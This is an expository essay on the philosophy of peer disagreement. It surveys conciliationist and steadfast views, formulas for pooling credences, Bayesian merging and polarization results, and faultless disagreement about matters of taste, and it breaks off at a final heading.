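Conciliationists hold that when you discover a peer disagrees with you, you should move your credence significantly toward theirs. Christensen thinks the first diner should end up about as confident in 45 dollars as in 43. Richard Feldman, who writes about belief rather than degrees of belief, thinks both should suspend judgment. The diners are compromising on their credences, not on the amount, so neither should conclude that the share is 44 dollars.

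The view depends on a principle that Christensen, in *Disagreement as Evidence*, calls Independence. Under this principle, you must set aside the reasoning behind your own belief when judging how far to trust the other person's. Without it, the first diner could say, "The share is 43 dollars and he says 45, so he has made a mistake this time." Elga adds that a diner who favored her own answers could conclude that she is the better calculator without checking any of them. If she may be 70% sure that she is right whenever they differ, after a hundred disagreements she should believe that she was right in about seventy.

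Christensen also discusses a harder case, in which the first diner works the sum out on paper, checks it, and repeats it several times on a reliable calculator, always getting 43. Her friend, who has also been writing and pressing buttons, says he keeps getting 45. Many people think she hardly needs to lower her confidence in 43, and some philosophers conclude that she may treat her own result as evidence that he is wrong. A conciliationist can reply that two people who had both checked so carefully would almost never differ, so one of them is probably joking, lying or confused. She can rule this out for herself more easily than for him. This reasoning does not assume that 43 is correct, so it respects Independence.

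The reply works less well against someone who disputes nearly everything you believe, including that you can think straight. Once you set aside the disputed beliefs, you have almost nothing left to assess them with. Christensen suggests that you need to move toward the other person's view only to the extent that you have positive, independent reason to think they are likely to be right. This would stop a sceptic from forcing you to give up all your beliefs, though Christensen offers it only as a sketch.

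### The case for staying put

On the steadfast view, a person can reasonably keep the same credence after learning that a peer disagrees. Peter van Inwagen defended this by appealing to private evidence, arguing that you may have an insight that you cannot pass on to the other person. Feldman replied with a case in which two people with equally good eyesight look out over a college lawn. One seems to see the dean standing there and the other sees nobody. Each has private evidence, but each knows that the other has it too, so both should become much less confident.

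Thomas Kelly's 2005 argument is stronger because it does not allow anyone to favor their own opinion. Suppose the first diner did the sum correctly. Before the disagreement, her evidence was the bill. Afterwards, it also includes her conclusion of 43 and an equally good calculator's conclusion of 45. These two opinions have equal weight and cancel out, which leaves the bill. Since the bill supports 43, she should keep her opinion, but the second diner should change his because the bill never supported it.

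This view correctly favors the diner whose arithmetic is right, but neither diner can use it to find out who that is. If the first diner's confidence already rested partly on her record of calculating well, the second diner's answer cancels some of that support and leaves her with less than she had before. And if only the bill matters, she could ignore a thousand people who calculate as well as she does and all got 45. Kelly later gave up the argument.

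In 2010 Kelly proposed the total evidence view, on which both the original evidence and the opinions of the people who disagree count. In his main example, two people have evidence that supports a credence of 0.3 in some hypothesis. Both misread it badly, one arriving at 0.7 and the other at 0.9, and they split the difference and settle on 0.8. Kelly finds it implausible that they could make 0.8 reasonable just by comparing their mistakes. Christensen responds by separating the reasonableness of a change in belief from the reasonableness of the belief that results. A man who irrationally believes that there is a burglar in the house, and finds nobody upstairs, reasonably infers that the burglar is downstairs, but the belief he ends up with is still unreasonable. In the same way, the two people may have been right to split the difference and still be wrong to have a credence of 0.8.

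That seems a fair answer to the example, but Kelly is surely right that a complete account of what someone should believe must include the evidence they started with. His view is hard to apply, though, because it includes no formula for how much the original evidence should count, and people who have misread their evidence are unlikely to judge its strength well.

### Turning "equal weight" into a formula

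Suppose now that both diners think the share is 43 dollars, one with credence $p = 0.8$ and the other with credence $q = 0.6$. A pooling rule combines these into a single credence.

| Rule | Formula | Result for 0.8 and 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | $\frac{p+q}{2}$ | 0.70 |
| Geometric | $\frac{\sqrt{pq}}{\sqrt{pq}+\sqrt{(1-p)(1-q)}}$ | 0.71 |
| Multiplicative | $\frac{pq}{pq+(1-p)(1-q)}$ | 0.86 |

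All three rules give the same answer if the diners swap credences, so each arguably gives them equal weight. People already use the linear rule. Cocchiaro and Trpin report in *The Puzzle of Scientific Disagreement* that experts who assess proposals for Horizon Europe, the European Union's research fund, often average their individual scores to get the group's score.

The multiplicative rule, called Upco, comes from *Updating on the Credences of Others* (Easwaran, Fenton-Glynn and colleagues, 2016). It is easiest to understand in odds. A credence of 0.8 is odds of 4 to 1, and 0.6 is odds of 1.5 to 1. The multiplicative rule multiplies these odds to get 6 to 1, which is a credence of 6/7, or 0.86. The geometric rule takes the square root of that product to get about 2.45 to 1, which is a credence of 0.71.

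Two people can be right to end up more confident than either was alone. For example, a doctor who is 97% confident in a dosage might ask an equally qualified colleague to work it out independently, and the colleague might arrive at the same dosage with 96% confidence. Christensen points out that the doctor should now be more confident, whereas averaging would make her slightly less so. The colleague's 96%, though lower than her own figure, is strong evidence that the dosage is right. The multiplicative rule raises her confidence above 99.8%.

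Easwaran and colleagues show that the rule agrees exactly with Bayes' rule if the first diner thinks her friend's chance of announcing a credence $q$ is proportional to $q$ when the claim is true and to $1-q$ when it is false. An announcement of 0.6 is then 1.5 times as likely if the claim is true as if it is false, so by Bayes' rule she should multiply her odds by 1.5. Easwaran and colleagues intend the simple rule for equally reliable people with independent evidence. If two people read the same forecast of an 80% chance of rain, the rule takes them to 94% because it counts the forecast twice, while averaging correctly leaves them at 80%. *Updating on the Credences of Others* also gives a modified version of the rule for people with shared background knowledge.

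So the choice between the rules depends on why the two people hold their credences. The case of the two duellists will add a complication, since people who act together may also want different things.

### When the order changes the answer

In Wilson's example, two people know that a coin is either fair or certain to land heads every time. One has a credence of 0.8 that it always lands heads, and the other has a credence of 0.2. The coin then lands heads, which is twice as likely if it always does so than if it is fair, so each person should double their odds. If they average their credences before the toss, both move to 0.5 and then to 0.667. If they see the toss first, they move to 0.889 and 0.333, which average to 0.611. Their final credence therefore depends on the order in which they got the same information. Wilson adds that if they learn of the disagreement and the toss at the same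 moment, the averaging rule does not determine a credence.

Each of the other two rules does better in a different situation. In the last column of this table, only the person who started at 0.8 has seen the toss when the two compare credences.

| Rule | Compare, then see the toss | Both see the toss, then compare | One sees the toss, then they compare |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 0.667 | 0.611 | 0.544 |
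| Geometric | 0.667 | 0.667 | 0.586 |
| Multiplicative | 0.667 | 0.800 | 0.667 |

The geometric rule works when both people have seen the new evidence, a property statisticians call external Bayesianity. Stewart and Quintana's *Learning and Pooling, Pooling and Learning* describes this property as a central concern of research on pooling. The multiplicative rule fails in this case because the toss has doubled both people's odds, and multiplying them counts it twice. When only one person has seen the toss, the multiplicative rule correctly counts it once, while the geometric rule gives it too little weight.

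Averaging can also reverse something both people agree on. Jehle and Fitelson's *What Is the “Equal Weight View”?* (2009) gives an example with two claims, adapted here to rain and wind.

| | First person | Second person | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rain and wind | 0.10 | 0.55 | 0.325 |
| Rain, no wind | 0.20 | 0.25 | 0.225 |
| Wind, no rain | 0.30 | 0.15 | 0.225 |
| Neither | 0.40 | 0.05 | 0.225 |

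If they average first and then learn that it is raining, their credence in wind is 0.325/0.55, or 0.59. If they learn about the rain first, their credences in wind are 0.33 and 0.69, which average to 0.51. Averaging also reverses a view they shared, that rain makes wind less likely. Before averaging, rain lowers the first person's credence in wind from 0.40 to 0.33 and the second's from 0.70 to 0.69. After averaging, rain raises their credence from 0.55 to 0.59.

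The order in which you meet people can also affect your final credence. Someone with a credence of 0.3 who averages first with a peer at 0.5 and then with one at 0.8 ends up at 0.6. Meeting them in the opposite order gives 0.525, and averaging all three credences at once gives 0.533. Gardiner argues in *The Commutativity of Evidence* that conciliationism, as philosophers usually understand it, has this fault. Stewart Cohen's remedy is to keep a running average over everyone you have met, but this requires remembering, for every claim, how many people have already influenced you. The multiplicative rule gives 0.63 regardless of the order.

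Pettigrew and Weisberg (2025), in *Jeffrey Pooling*, extend this point to opinions on different claims. Suppose you read one columnist on whether a candidate will win a seat. You pool your credence with the columnist's and adjust your other credences to fit, such as your credence that the candidate's party will win a majority. Then you do the same with a second columnist, who writes about another seat. Pettigrew and Weisberg prove that, among rules that meet four conditions, only the multiplicative rule guarantees the same result whichever columnist you read first. The rule must treat the two people alike, keep two credences of 0.5 at 0.5, avoid sudden jumps, and give a higher result when one person's credence rises while the other's stays at 0.5.

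These results count against the idea that equal weight always means averaging. Using a different argument, Bradley (2017) similarly finds in *Learning from others* that linear averaging fits with Bayesian updating only in trivial circumstances. But conciliationists can give up averaging. In Elga's formulation, once you discover a disagreement, your credence that you are right should equal the credence you would earlier have given to being right if such a disagreement arose. Wilson observes that this is just Bayesian updating, and that the equal weighting comes entirely from the definition of a peer.

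### Whether conciliationism defeats itself

Competent philosophers disagree about conciliationism. A conciliationist who regards them as peers should therefore lose confidence in conciliationism, and perhaps abandon it.

The objection does not show that conciliationism is false. Christensen compares it with a much more modest principle: if you have thought about something for ten minutes, and a thousand better-informed people have thought about it at length and independently reached the opposite conclusion, you should not go on believing it. If a thousand such people rejected that principle, it would require you to give it up too, but this possibility is hardly a reason to think it false now. Elga instead exempts conciliationism from its own advice, because he holds that any fundamental rule for forming beliefs must presuppose its own correctness. Critics find the exemption arbitrary, and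 it does look like the special treatment that conciliationists deny to everyone else.

In 2024 Jonathan Dixon extended the objection, arguing that any defence of conciliationism will rest on premises that peers dispute, so a conciliationist cannot rely on the defence either. Justin replied in 2025 that the argument works only if disagreement always requires people to suspend judgment. With credences, the outcome depends on how opinion is distributed. Suppose eight philosophers have a credence of 0.8 in conciliationism and two have a credence of 0.1. Averaging takes them all to 0.66, so they still think it more likely true than not. This answers the claim that conciliationism always undermines itself, but the reply is weaker if most philosophers turn out to be against the view.

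Justin also defends Independence by narrowing it. Suppose Rory has just read a magazine article about the Black Death, and Max, normally her equal in general historical knowledge, says it never happened. On Justin's reading, Rory must set aside the common knowledge on which she and Max are peers, but she may still use what she learned from the article. Justin admits this gives the wrong result if Max has read the same article, since the two are presumably equally good at reading. Christensen's approach to the overchecked bill works better here, because Rory can reason that a well-read adult who denies the Black Death is probably joking.

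Justin's larger aim is to separate what is special about peers from the more general question of how to respond to higher-order evidence. Suppose a pilot calculates that she has enough fuel, then learns that the air at her altitude may be thin enough to impair her reasoning without her noticing. This is higher-order evidence because it concerns how well she has handled her other evidence, not the fuel. Philosophers still dispute whether such evidence should change her credence about the fuel. Justin argues that if it should, conciliationism probably follows, because a peer's disagreement is evidence of the same kind.

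### Scientists who hold their ground

Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, the epidemiologists Johan Giesecke and Neil Ferguson disagreed in public about what share of infected people would die and whether measures such as closing schools would make much difference to deaths in the long run. Giesecke advised Sweden's public health agency, and Ferguson led the response team at Imperial College London. Neither gave way. Cocchiaro and Trpin (2025) argue that the two were plausibly peers, in the ordinary sense of being equally well placed to judge, and that both therefore fell short of what conciliationism requires.

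Philosophers of science often praise this sort of stubbornness. Computer models by Kevin Zollman suggest that scientists who resist strong evidence against a favorite theory can keep a disagreement going long enough to stop their field from settling on a mistake. Cocchiaro and Trpin conclude that scientists face real and conflicting demands to conciliate and to hold firm, and that which demand is stronger depends on the circumstances. When a dispute concerns a simple fact and no more evidence is expected, as when two friends glimpse a distant car and disagree about its make, people should usually conciliate. When research will continue, holding firm may be better, though scientists who advise governments must also consider the harm they could do if they are wrong.

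However, the group may not need stubborn beliefs to get these benefits. A field needs people to keep testing unpopular theories, but someone can test a theory while giving it a credence of only 0.5, or even 0.1. Ferguson could have moved his estimate toward Giesecke's and still spent the following months looking for evidence that his original figure was right.

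## Galileo and Pope Urban VIII, who read the same observations differently

In 1633 the Roman Inquisition convicted Galileo of heresy for holding that the sun is at the center of the universe. Pope Urban VIII maintained that the Earth is. In *Dimensions of Disagreement*, Oktar and colleagues use the dispute to show what a comparison of credences leaves out. If Galileo's credence in a central sun was near 1 and Urban's was near 0, their credences differed almost as much as possible. But early sun-centered and Earth-centered models predicted much the same positions for the planets. Supporters of the two models would have given nearly the same chance of an eclipse on a particular date, though they would have reached that figure from different pictures of the universe and explained it differently.

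Both sides also found support in the fact that the stars look the same size all year. Geocentrists thought the stars were fairly close and looked the same size because the Earth, at the center, stayed the same distance from them. Heliocentrists thought the stars were so far away that the Earth's movement around the sun made no visible difference.

Some invented credences show what "support" means here. Suppose the stars would visibly grow and shrink over the year if the sun were central and the stars were nearby. Their constant size then rules out that possibility, and each astronomer rescales his credences in the other two.

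| | Geocentrist before | Geocentrist after | Heliocentrist before | Heliocentrist after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earth at center | 0.80 | 0.94 | 0.20 | 0.25 |
| Sun at center, stars far away | 0.05 | 0.06 | 0.60 | 0.75 |
| Sun at center, stars nearby | 0.15 | 0 | 0.20 | 0 |

Each astronomer becomes more confident of his own picture as a whole, but both become less confident that the sun is at the center, because a central Earth also predicted what they saw. The heliocentrist's credence falls from 0.80 to 0.75 and the geocentrist's from 0.20 to 0.06, so the divergence grows from 0.60 to 0.69. Both apply Bayes' rule correctly, but they differ in how they connect the position of the sun with the distance of the stars.

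The two camps are a simplification, as Oktar and colleagues acknowledge, since many astronomers held models somewhere in between.

### Measuring a difference in representation

One way to compare representations is to ask each person how similar various things are, and then compare the answers. To a geocentrist, Mars and the sun belong together because both circle the Earth. To a heliocentrist, Earth and Mars belong together because both are planets. On a scale from 0 to 1, they might rate the three possible pairs like this:

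| Pair | Geocentrist | Heliocentrist |
|---|---|---|
| Earth and Mars | 0.1 | 0.7 |
| Earth and sun | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Mars and sun | 0.7 | 0.1 |

The correlation between the two columns measures how well the representations match, on a scale from −1 to 1. Each person's average rating is 0.3, so the geocentrist's ratings differ from the average by −0.2, −0.2 and 0.4, and the heliocentrist's by 0.4, −0.2 and −0.2. Multiplying these differences row by row and adding the products gives −0.12. The squared differences add up to 0.24 for each person, and −0.12 divided by 0.24 gives a correlation of −0.5. A third person who rated every pair 0.1 higher than the geocentrist would have a correlation of 1 with him, because raising every rating by the same amount doesn't change the differences from the average.

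Oktar and colleagues explain why the pattern is the right thing to compare. Your experience of red might be like my experience of green, but we could still discuss colors without difficulty if we both found red more like purple than like green. The method also doesn't require direct access to anyone's mind. It does require many more questions than estimating divergence, which takes only one answer from each person. Asking about every pair takes three questions for three items and 190 for 20 items.

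Differences of this kind seem common even for everyday words. Oktar and colleagues describe a 2023 study in which Marti and others collected similarity ratings for common animals and for politicians. The ratings suggested that 10 to 30 versions of each concept exist in the population, but people wrongly believed that others shared their version.

Similarity ratings capture only part of a representation, however. The argument about the stars depended on the claim that if the Earth moved, nearby stars would change size. Two astronomers could agree on how similar every pair of objects is and still disagree about that link between the Earth's motion and the stars' size.

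### When shared evidence brings credences together

Aumann's theorem is about people who have the same prior and different evidence. In 1962 the mathematicians David Blackwell and Lester Dubins considered people who have different priors and see the same evidence, without end. Let $P_R$ and $P_O$ be Ruth's and Omar's credences about an infinite sequence of observations, and let $d_n$ be the largest divergence between them on any claim about that sequence after they have both seen the first $n$ observations:

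$$d_n = \max_A \left| P_R(A \mid x_1,\dots,x_n) - P_O(A \mid x_1,\dots,x_n) \right|$$

The theorem's main condition, called absolute continuity, is that Ruth gives credence zero to every claim to which Omar gives credence zero. If this holds, Ruth has credence 1 that $d_n$ will shrink to zero. If it also holds with the names exchanged, both are certain that their credences will merge.

QuantEcon's lecture *Merging of Opinions* proves the theorem by following the ratio of the probabilities that Ruth and Omar gave to everything they have seen so far. Under the condition, this ratio approaches a finite number above zero. Once it has almost stopped changing, each new observation surprises them about equally, which can only happen if they are making nearly the same predictions.

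The lecture's main example is a coin of unknown bias. A sceptic starts by expecting heads 11% of the time and an optimist starts by expecting it 89% of the time, but neither rules out any bias between 0 and 1. With the priors in the example, their forecasts for the next toss differ by $7/(n+9)$ after $n$ tosses, which is 0.78 at the start and 0.06 after a hundred tosses. Agreement on every claim about the infinite future takes much longer. QuantEcon simulated 80 coins, drawing their biases from the sceptic's prior, and the average $d_n$ was still 0.49 after 500 tosses and 0.30 after 2,000. The theorem doesn't determine how long merging takes, and the largest divergence can grow before it shrinks.

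Nielsen and Stewart stress in *Persistent Disagreement and Polarization in a Bayesian Setting* that merging is certain only according to the agents' own probabilities. Ruth gives merging a probability of 1, but it may not happen if the actual world is one she gave a probability of 0. Economists have still often used results like this one to defend the common prior, arguing that people with enough shared experience would end up with the same credences anyway.

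### How merging can fail

Evidence most plainly fails to bring people into agreement when they are certain of incompatible things. If Ruth is certain that a coin lands heads 30% of the time and Omar is certain that it lands heads 75% of the time, no run of tosses will change either view, and their forecasts for the next toss will always differ by 0.45. Similarly, if Urban's credence that the sun is at the center was exactly zero, Bayes' rule would have kept it at zero whatever Galileo showed him.

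Nielsen and Stewart argue that even reasonable people have to give some possibilities a credence of zero when there are too many of them. For example, someone who spreads their credence evenly over every bias from 0 to 1 has to give each exact value zero.

Suppose that Omar does this, while Ruth gives a credence of 0.3 to the coin's being exactly fair and spreads the other 0.7 evenly. Ruth's credences then divide into a part that meets Blackwell and Dubins's condition, with weight $\delta = 0.7$, and a part that conflicts completely with Omar's, with weight 0.3. A general result proved by Nielsen and Stewart implies that she should give a probability of 0.7 to their credences merging and 0.3 to $d_n$ rising toward 1, its highest possible value. If the coin is in fact fair, Ruth will become almost certain that it is exactly fair, while Omar's credence in this will stay at zero. Yet both will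 give heads on the next toss a probability close to 50%, so, like the astronomers, they will make the same predictions but have incompatible accounts of what lies behind them.

Agreement can also fail when nobody gives anything a credence of zero, because people may be unsure how to interpret the evidence. Acemoglu, Chernozhukov and Yildiz (2016), in *Fragility of asymptotic agreement under Bayesian learning*, give an example, adapted here to two economists who read study after study of a policy. Ruth starts with a credence of 1/3 that the policy works, and Omar starts with 2/3. Ruth is almost certain that about 70% of studies will be favorable if it works and about 30% if it does not. Omar is almost certain of 72% and 28%. Both allow a margin of half a percentage point either way. Both also leave a tiny probability that the studies are uninformative, in which case any percentage of them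 could be favorable.

After many thousands of studies, 70% have been favorable. Ruth concludes that the policy works. Omar expected 72% or 28%, and luck cannot explain the difference with so many studies, so he decides they are uninformative and goes back to 2/3. If the figure had been 72%, Omar would have been convinced and Ruth would have gone back to 1/3. As the initial doubt about the studies approaches zero, the economists' final beliefs differ by at least 1/3 whatever the percentage. Both can foresee this, and each expects to be the only one who learns the truth.

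This is consistent with Blackwell and Dubins's theorem, which covers only claims that the observations would eventually settle. Ruth and Omar agree about what percentage of future studies will be favorable but disagree about whether the policy works, which that percentage alone does not determine.

Acemoglu and colleagues give a good example of why people should sometimes reason as Omar does, though his retreat may look perverse. Nuclear residue at one site is evidence that a country has a secret weapons program, and residue at three sites is stronger evidence. But if inspectors found it in every building in the country, they would start to suspect their instruments.

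The narrow ranges in the example are artificial, and the general result depends on how likely agents think surprising percentages are. Acemoglu and colleagues show that for any standard model of learning, some arbitrarily small amount of doubt about the signals produces lasting disagreement, if the doubt takes the right form. Disagreement can last when an agent's credence falls off slowly for percentages further from the expected one, but if it falls off as quickly as a normal distribution does, the agents still come to agree as the doubt shrinks. So shared evidence does not guarantee agreement, but the result gives no reason to expect disagreement in every case. Acemoglu and colleagues also prove that two people's credences can stay close for a long time and then separate as the two begin to draw on finer details of the data.

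### How one statement can drive people apart

In these examples, evidence fails to resolve a disagreement, but it can also create one between people who initially agreed. Suppose Ruth and Omar both have a credence of 0.5 in a claim $H$, and then hear a source assert it. They agree that an honest source is right 90% of the time and a dishonest one 10% of the time. Ruth's credence that this source is honest is 0.9, and Omar's is 0.1.

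For Ruth, the probability that the source would assert $H$ if it were true is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82. The probability that it would assert $H$ if it were false is 0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.18. Since she started at 0.5, Bayes' rule gives

$$P_R(H \mid \text{assertion}) = \frac{0.82 \times 0.5}{0.82 \times 0.5 + 0.18 \times 0.5} = 0.82$$

The two probabilities are reversed for Omar, so he moves to 0.18. One statement has increased the divergence between the two agents from 0 to 0.64, and both have followed Bayes' rule exactly.

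Ruth and Omar's views of the source's honesty would move closer if they heard it make claims they can check, but not if they only heard more claims they can't. If $H$ turns out to be true, each multiplies their odds that the source is honest by nine, which takes Ruth from 0.9 to 0.99 and Omar from 0.1 to 0.5. A second correct statement takes Omar to 0.9. If the source then asserts something new to which both assign probability 0.5, both move toward believing it, Ruth to 0.90 and Omar to 0.82.

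Psychologists long regarded this sort of polarization as a clear sign of bias. Lee Ross and Craig Anderson wrote in 1982 that it was "in contrast to any normative strategy imaginable". Jern, Chang and Kemp (2014), in *Belief polarization is not always irrational*, worked out when that is wrong. Two people update in opposite directions when

$$[P_A(H \mid D) - P_A(H)]\,[P_B(H \mid D) - P_B(H)] < 0$$

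where $D$ is the evidence. The direction in which a person moves depends on whether $D$ is more probable, in that person's view, if $H$ is true or if it is false. Jern and colleagues assume that the two people agree about which things influence which, and how strongly, and differ only in their starting credences. If everything that influences the evidence does so through $H$, the two must move in the same direction. They can move in opposite directions when something else also affects the evidence, as the source's honesty does in the example.

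Jern and colleagues apply this to a well-known experiment from 1979, in which supporters and opponents of the death penalty read two invented studies, one finding that it deters crime and the other that it does not. Each side became more convinced of its original view. In the model, Alice has a credence of 0.8 that the death penalty deters crime, but only 0.2 that most experts think so. Bob's figures are the reverse, so each believes that most experts probably disagree with them. Both assume that when the experts are right, a study has a 90% chance of reaching the correct result, and that when they are wrong, their bias makes either result equally likely. A negative study lowers Alice's credence to 0.67 and Bob's to 0.07. A positive one then raises them to 0.88 and 0.12, further apart than they began. Alice gains confidence because she would expect conflicting results from experts who were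 biased against the truth.

The model reproduces most of the pattern in the original data, where the two groups usually moved in the same direction after a single study but by different amounts. Jern and colleagues argue that the experiment alone cannot show that the participants were irrational, but they do not claim that the participants reasoned this way. The model does not need specially chosen probabilities to produce polarization. When Jern and colleagues filled in the probabilities at random, between about 5% and 12% of cases produced polarization, depending on the structure and the sampling method.

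In *Rational Polarization*, Kevin Dorst raises a problem that this approach leaves open. On standard Bayesian assumptions, people's current credence must equal their own estimate of what their rational credence will be later. Ruth meets this requirement. Before the source speaks, she thinks it equally likely to assert $H$ or deny it, so she expects to end up at 0.82 or 0.18, which average to her current 0.5. She can predict that she and Omar will separate, but not which way she will go. Real people, however, can often predict the direction. For example, someone who moves to a very liberal town may well foresee becoming more liberal. Differences in background belief cannot make such a predictable shift rational within the standard model, and Dorst argues for changing the model.

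Real cases are hard to classify. In September 2018 Americans watched Christine Blasey Ford and the Supreme Court nominee Brett Kavanaugh testify before a Senate committee. *Change My View?* (Freeborn, Alikhani and Sicilia, 2026) cites polls in which 32% of people believed Ford beforehand, 26% believed Kavanaugh and 42% were unsure. Afterwards the figures were 45%, 33% and 22%, with 73% of Democrats believing her and 74% of Republicans believing him. The polls cannot show whether people trusted the witnesses differently from the start and updated correctly, or believed whatever suited their party, because both would produce these results.

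Freeborn and colleagues' own data come from 3,051 discussions on a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and award a badge to any reply that changes it. Replies that conceded a point or showed empathy were more likely to earn a badge. Replies that attacked the poster's assumptions or changed the subject were less likely to earn one, as were replies that used logic and evidence, though by a smaller margin. Freeborn and colleagues suggest that a concession first brings people's background beliefs closer, so that later evidence affects both people in the same way. The data fit this idea but are weak evidence for it. A badge records that one person acknowledged a change of view, which doesn't show that the two people's credences converged. The styles of reply were also not randomly assigned, and language models did most of the labelling.

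### What people count as disagreement

All these results use divergence to measure whether people are moving together or apart. In *Disagreement Judgments Capture More than Differences in Beliefs*, Oktar and colleagues tested whether ordinary people judge disagreement in the same way. They assigned each of 238 adults in the United States to one of four domains: science, religion, politics or morality. The participants rated three statements in their domain from "Definitely False" (0) to "Definitely True" (100). For each statement, they then saw the ratings of four fictional people, one from each quarter of the scale, and marked how much they agreed or disagreed with each of these 12 people.

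Oktar and colleagues compared five statistical models of the answers. The simplest used only binary divergence, and the next added continuous divergence. The other three also added extremity (how far the participant's own rating was from the midpoint of the scale), direction (whether the character was on the participant's side and at least as extreme), or both. In these three models, the same gap could count for more or less depending on extremity or direction. The table shows how much worse each model was than the best one at predicting answers not used to fit it, measured in log probability.

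| What the model includes | Shortfall, with 95% interval |
|---|---|
| Binary divergence | 755.6 ± 85.5 |
| Binary and continuous divergence | 160.8 ± 37.6 |
| Both, plus direction | 165.2 ± 37.5 |
| Both, plus extremity | 13.8 ± 10.8 |
| Both, plus extremity and direction | 0 (best) |

Most of the improvement came from the size of the gap, but extremity added a great deal. Direction added nothing when the model included only the size of the gap, and only a little once it also included extremity. Extremity also helped predict how warm, competent and unbiased participants thought a character would seem, but direction made no statistically significant difference to those judgments.

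One explanation Oktar and colleagues offer connects these results with Galileo and Urban. People may treat a gap on one issue as a sign of a wider difference in worldview, and an extreme opinion may be a stronger sign than a moderate one. The experiment could not test this, because participants saw only a number for each character, not the character's reasons or other beliefs. The experiment also did not control how extreme the participants' own views were. People with extreme opinions may differ from others in ways that affect how they use a rating scale, so the result shows that extremity helps predict judgments of disagreement, but not that it causes them.

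## Two friends who disagree about whether a dish is tasty

Ruth and Omar are sharing a pot of chili. Ruth says it is tasty and Omar says it is not. Neither has a cold, and neither can point to anything the other has missed. They seem to disagree even though neither seems to have made a mistake.

A model that contains only credences cannot represent both that Ruth and Omar disagree about the chili and that neither of them is wrong. If the modeller treats "the chili is tasty" as a factual claim, like "it will rain at the station", Ruth's credence is close to 1 and Omar's is close to 0, so the divergence is almost as large as possible and one of them is badly wrong. If the modeller instead uses the claims "Ruth likes the chili" and "Omar likes the chili", both friends are sure that the first is true and the second is false, so the divergence is zero and the model no longer represents a disagreement.

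Treating tastiness as an ordinary fact also leads to odd advice. The diners who got different answers from the same bill each had a reason to lose confidence. If tastiness worked the same way, Ruth should become unsure whether the chili is tasty once she hears that Omar, whose palate is as good as hers, disagrees. But MacFarlane observes in *Relativism and Disagreement* (2006) that people do not seem to treat other people's disagreement as a reason for caution in calling a food delicious.

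Adding utilities lets the model represent that Ruth wants to eat the chili and Omar does not. But people with different utilities do not always disagree, since Omar can have the rice instead. The model still needs a rule for when two people who want different things disagree.

### Beliefs and attitudes

The American philosopher Charles Stevenson divided disagreements into two kinds in a 1941 essay, reprinted in *Facts and Values* (Stevenson 1963). Two people disagree in belief when their beliefs are incompatible, as when two doctors blame an illness on different causes. They disagree in attitude when one favors something that the other opposes or favors less. In Stevenson's example, two men plan to dine together but want to go to different restaurants. They could share every belief about the food and the prices and still disagree in attitude about where to eat.

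A disagreement about somebody's attitudes is a disagreement in belief, not in attitude. For example, two people may disagree about whether most voters will support a tax even though both detest it. Stevenson compares them to people who have opposed beliefs about head colds without having opposed head colds.

Stevenson added that neither person is content to leave the other's belief or attitude alone. This seems to rule out disagreement between people who have never met. But MacFarlane points out in *Assessment Sensitivity* (2014) that the ancient Greeks and Indians disagreed about whether to burn or bury the dead before either had heard of the other. He distinguishes the state of being in disagreement from the activity of having a disagreement, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Charles Leslie Stevenson* suggests that Stevenson was mostly interested in the activity. Stevenson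 also gave a simpler formula that fits the state: opposed beliefs cannot both be true, and opposed attitudes cannot both be satisfied. Ruth and Omar do not disagree in attitude by that formula if she can finish the pot while he eats something else, so it does not explain why they seem to disagree.

### Whether both friends can be right

Kölbel, in *Faultless Disagreement*, defines a faultless disagreement as one in which one person believes a claim, another believes its negation, and neither has made a mistake. He thinks most people accept that these occur, at least over matters of taste. He then gives a short proof that they cannot:

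1. Ruth believes that the chili is tasty, and Omar believes that it is not.
2. If it is tasty, Omar believes something untrue.
3. If it is not tasty, Ruth believes something untrue.
4. Believing something untrue is a mistake.
5. So one of them has made a mistake.

One way to soften the conclusion is to say, as the philosopher Crispin Wright once suggested, that two people could consider all the relevant evidence and reason perfectly even though one of them ended up with a false belief. Kölbel finds this puzzling, because a flawless way of judging whether sardines are tasty could then give the wrong answer.

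Kölbel changes the fourth step so that it is a mistake to believe a claim that is not true in one's own perspective. A perspective is a function that assigns truth or falsehood to every claim. "The chili is tasty" is true in Ruth's perspective and false in Omar's, so neither is mistaken. Claims about the number of chairs in a room have the same truth value in everyone's perspective, so if two people disagree about the number, at least one is mistaken. Kölbel argues that a sensible language needs both kinds of claim. Someone who calls chocolate ice cream delicious but has no wish to eat it under normal conditions has not mastered the word "delicious". Since what people wish to eat depends on their constitution, he thinks it would be unreasonable to require everyone to give the same answer.

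### The contextualist reply

Contextualists reject the first step of the proof. They hold that what "tasty" refers to depends on who is speaking, as it does with "I" or "here". On this view, Ruth has said that the chili pleases her, Omar has said that it does not please him, and both are right because each is describing their own taste.

MacFarlane objects that if calling the chili tasty meant only that the speaker liked it, the friends would disagree no more than two people who say "My name is John" and "My name is not John". Omar can naturally reply "No, it isn't" when Ruth calls the chili tasty, but that would be a strange reply if she had said only that she liked it. Kölbel adds an argument about changes of mind. On Monday someone believes that Matisse is better than Picasso, and also that she prefers Matisse. By Wednesday she has looked at more paintings and no longer thinks Matisse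 is better. She now thinks that Monday's belief about the painters was false but that her belief about her own preference was true, so they cannot have been the same belief.

A contextualist can answer that "tasty" refers to the taste of everyone in the conversation. If Ruth and Omar are choosing a dish for a party, she may be saying that the chili suits their shared taste, and he may be denying it. MacFarlane grants that this works reasonably well within a conversation but says it does not work between conversations. When he was ten, he said that fish sticks were delicious. He now says they are not, and he thinks he disagrees with his younger self, even though the two statements belong to different conversations.

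Plunkett and Sundell (2013), in *Disagreement and the Semantics of Normative and Evaluative Terms*, give contextualists a better answer. They argue that people who mean different things by a word can still disagree, because they may be negotiating how to use it. Plunkett and Sundell call this a metalinguistic negotiation. Suppose two basketball coaches know that a player is exactly six feet four and still argue about whether he is tall. The answer matters if only tall players will try out for center. Each coach uses "tall" in the way they want the other to use it, without mentioning the word or discussing its definition.

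In the later abstract of *Metalinguistic Negotiation*, Sundell and Plunkett describe this analysis as tailor-made for talk about taste. Marques replies in *What Metalinguistic Negotiations Can't Do* that such a negotiation is neither necessary nor sufficient for a genuine dispute about value. The chili example gives her view some support. If the friends are writing a menu and "tasty" decides what goes on it, they have a reason to negotiate. But Omar might agree to call the chili tasty from now on and still find it horrible, in which case Ruth wouldn't have the agreement she wanted.

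### Truth that depends on who is judging

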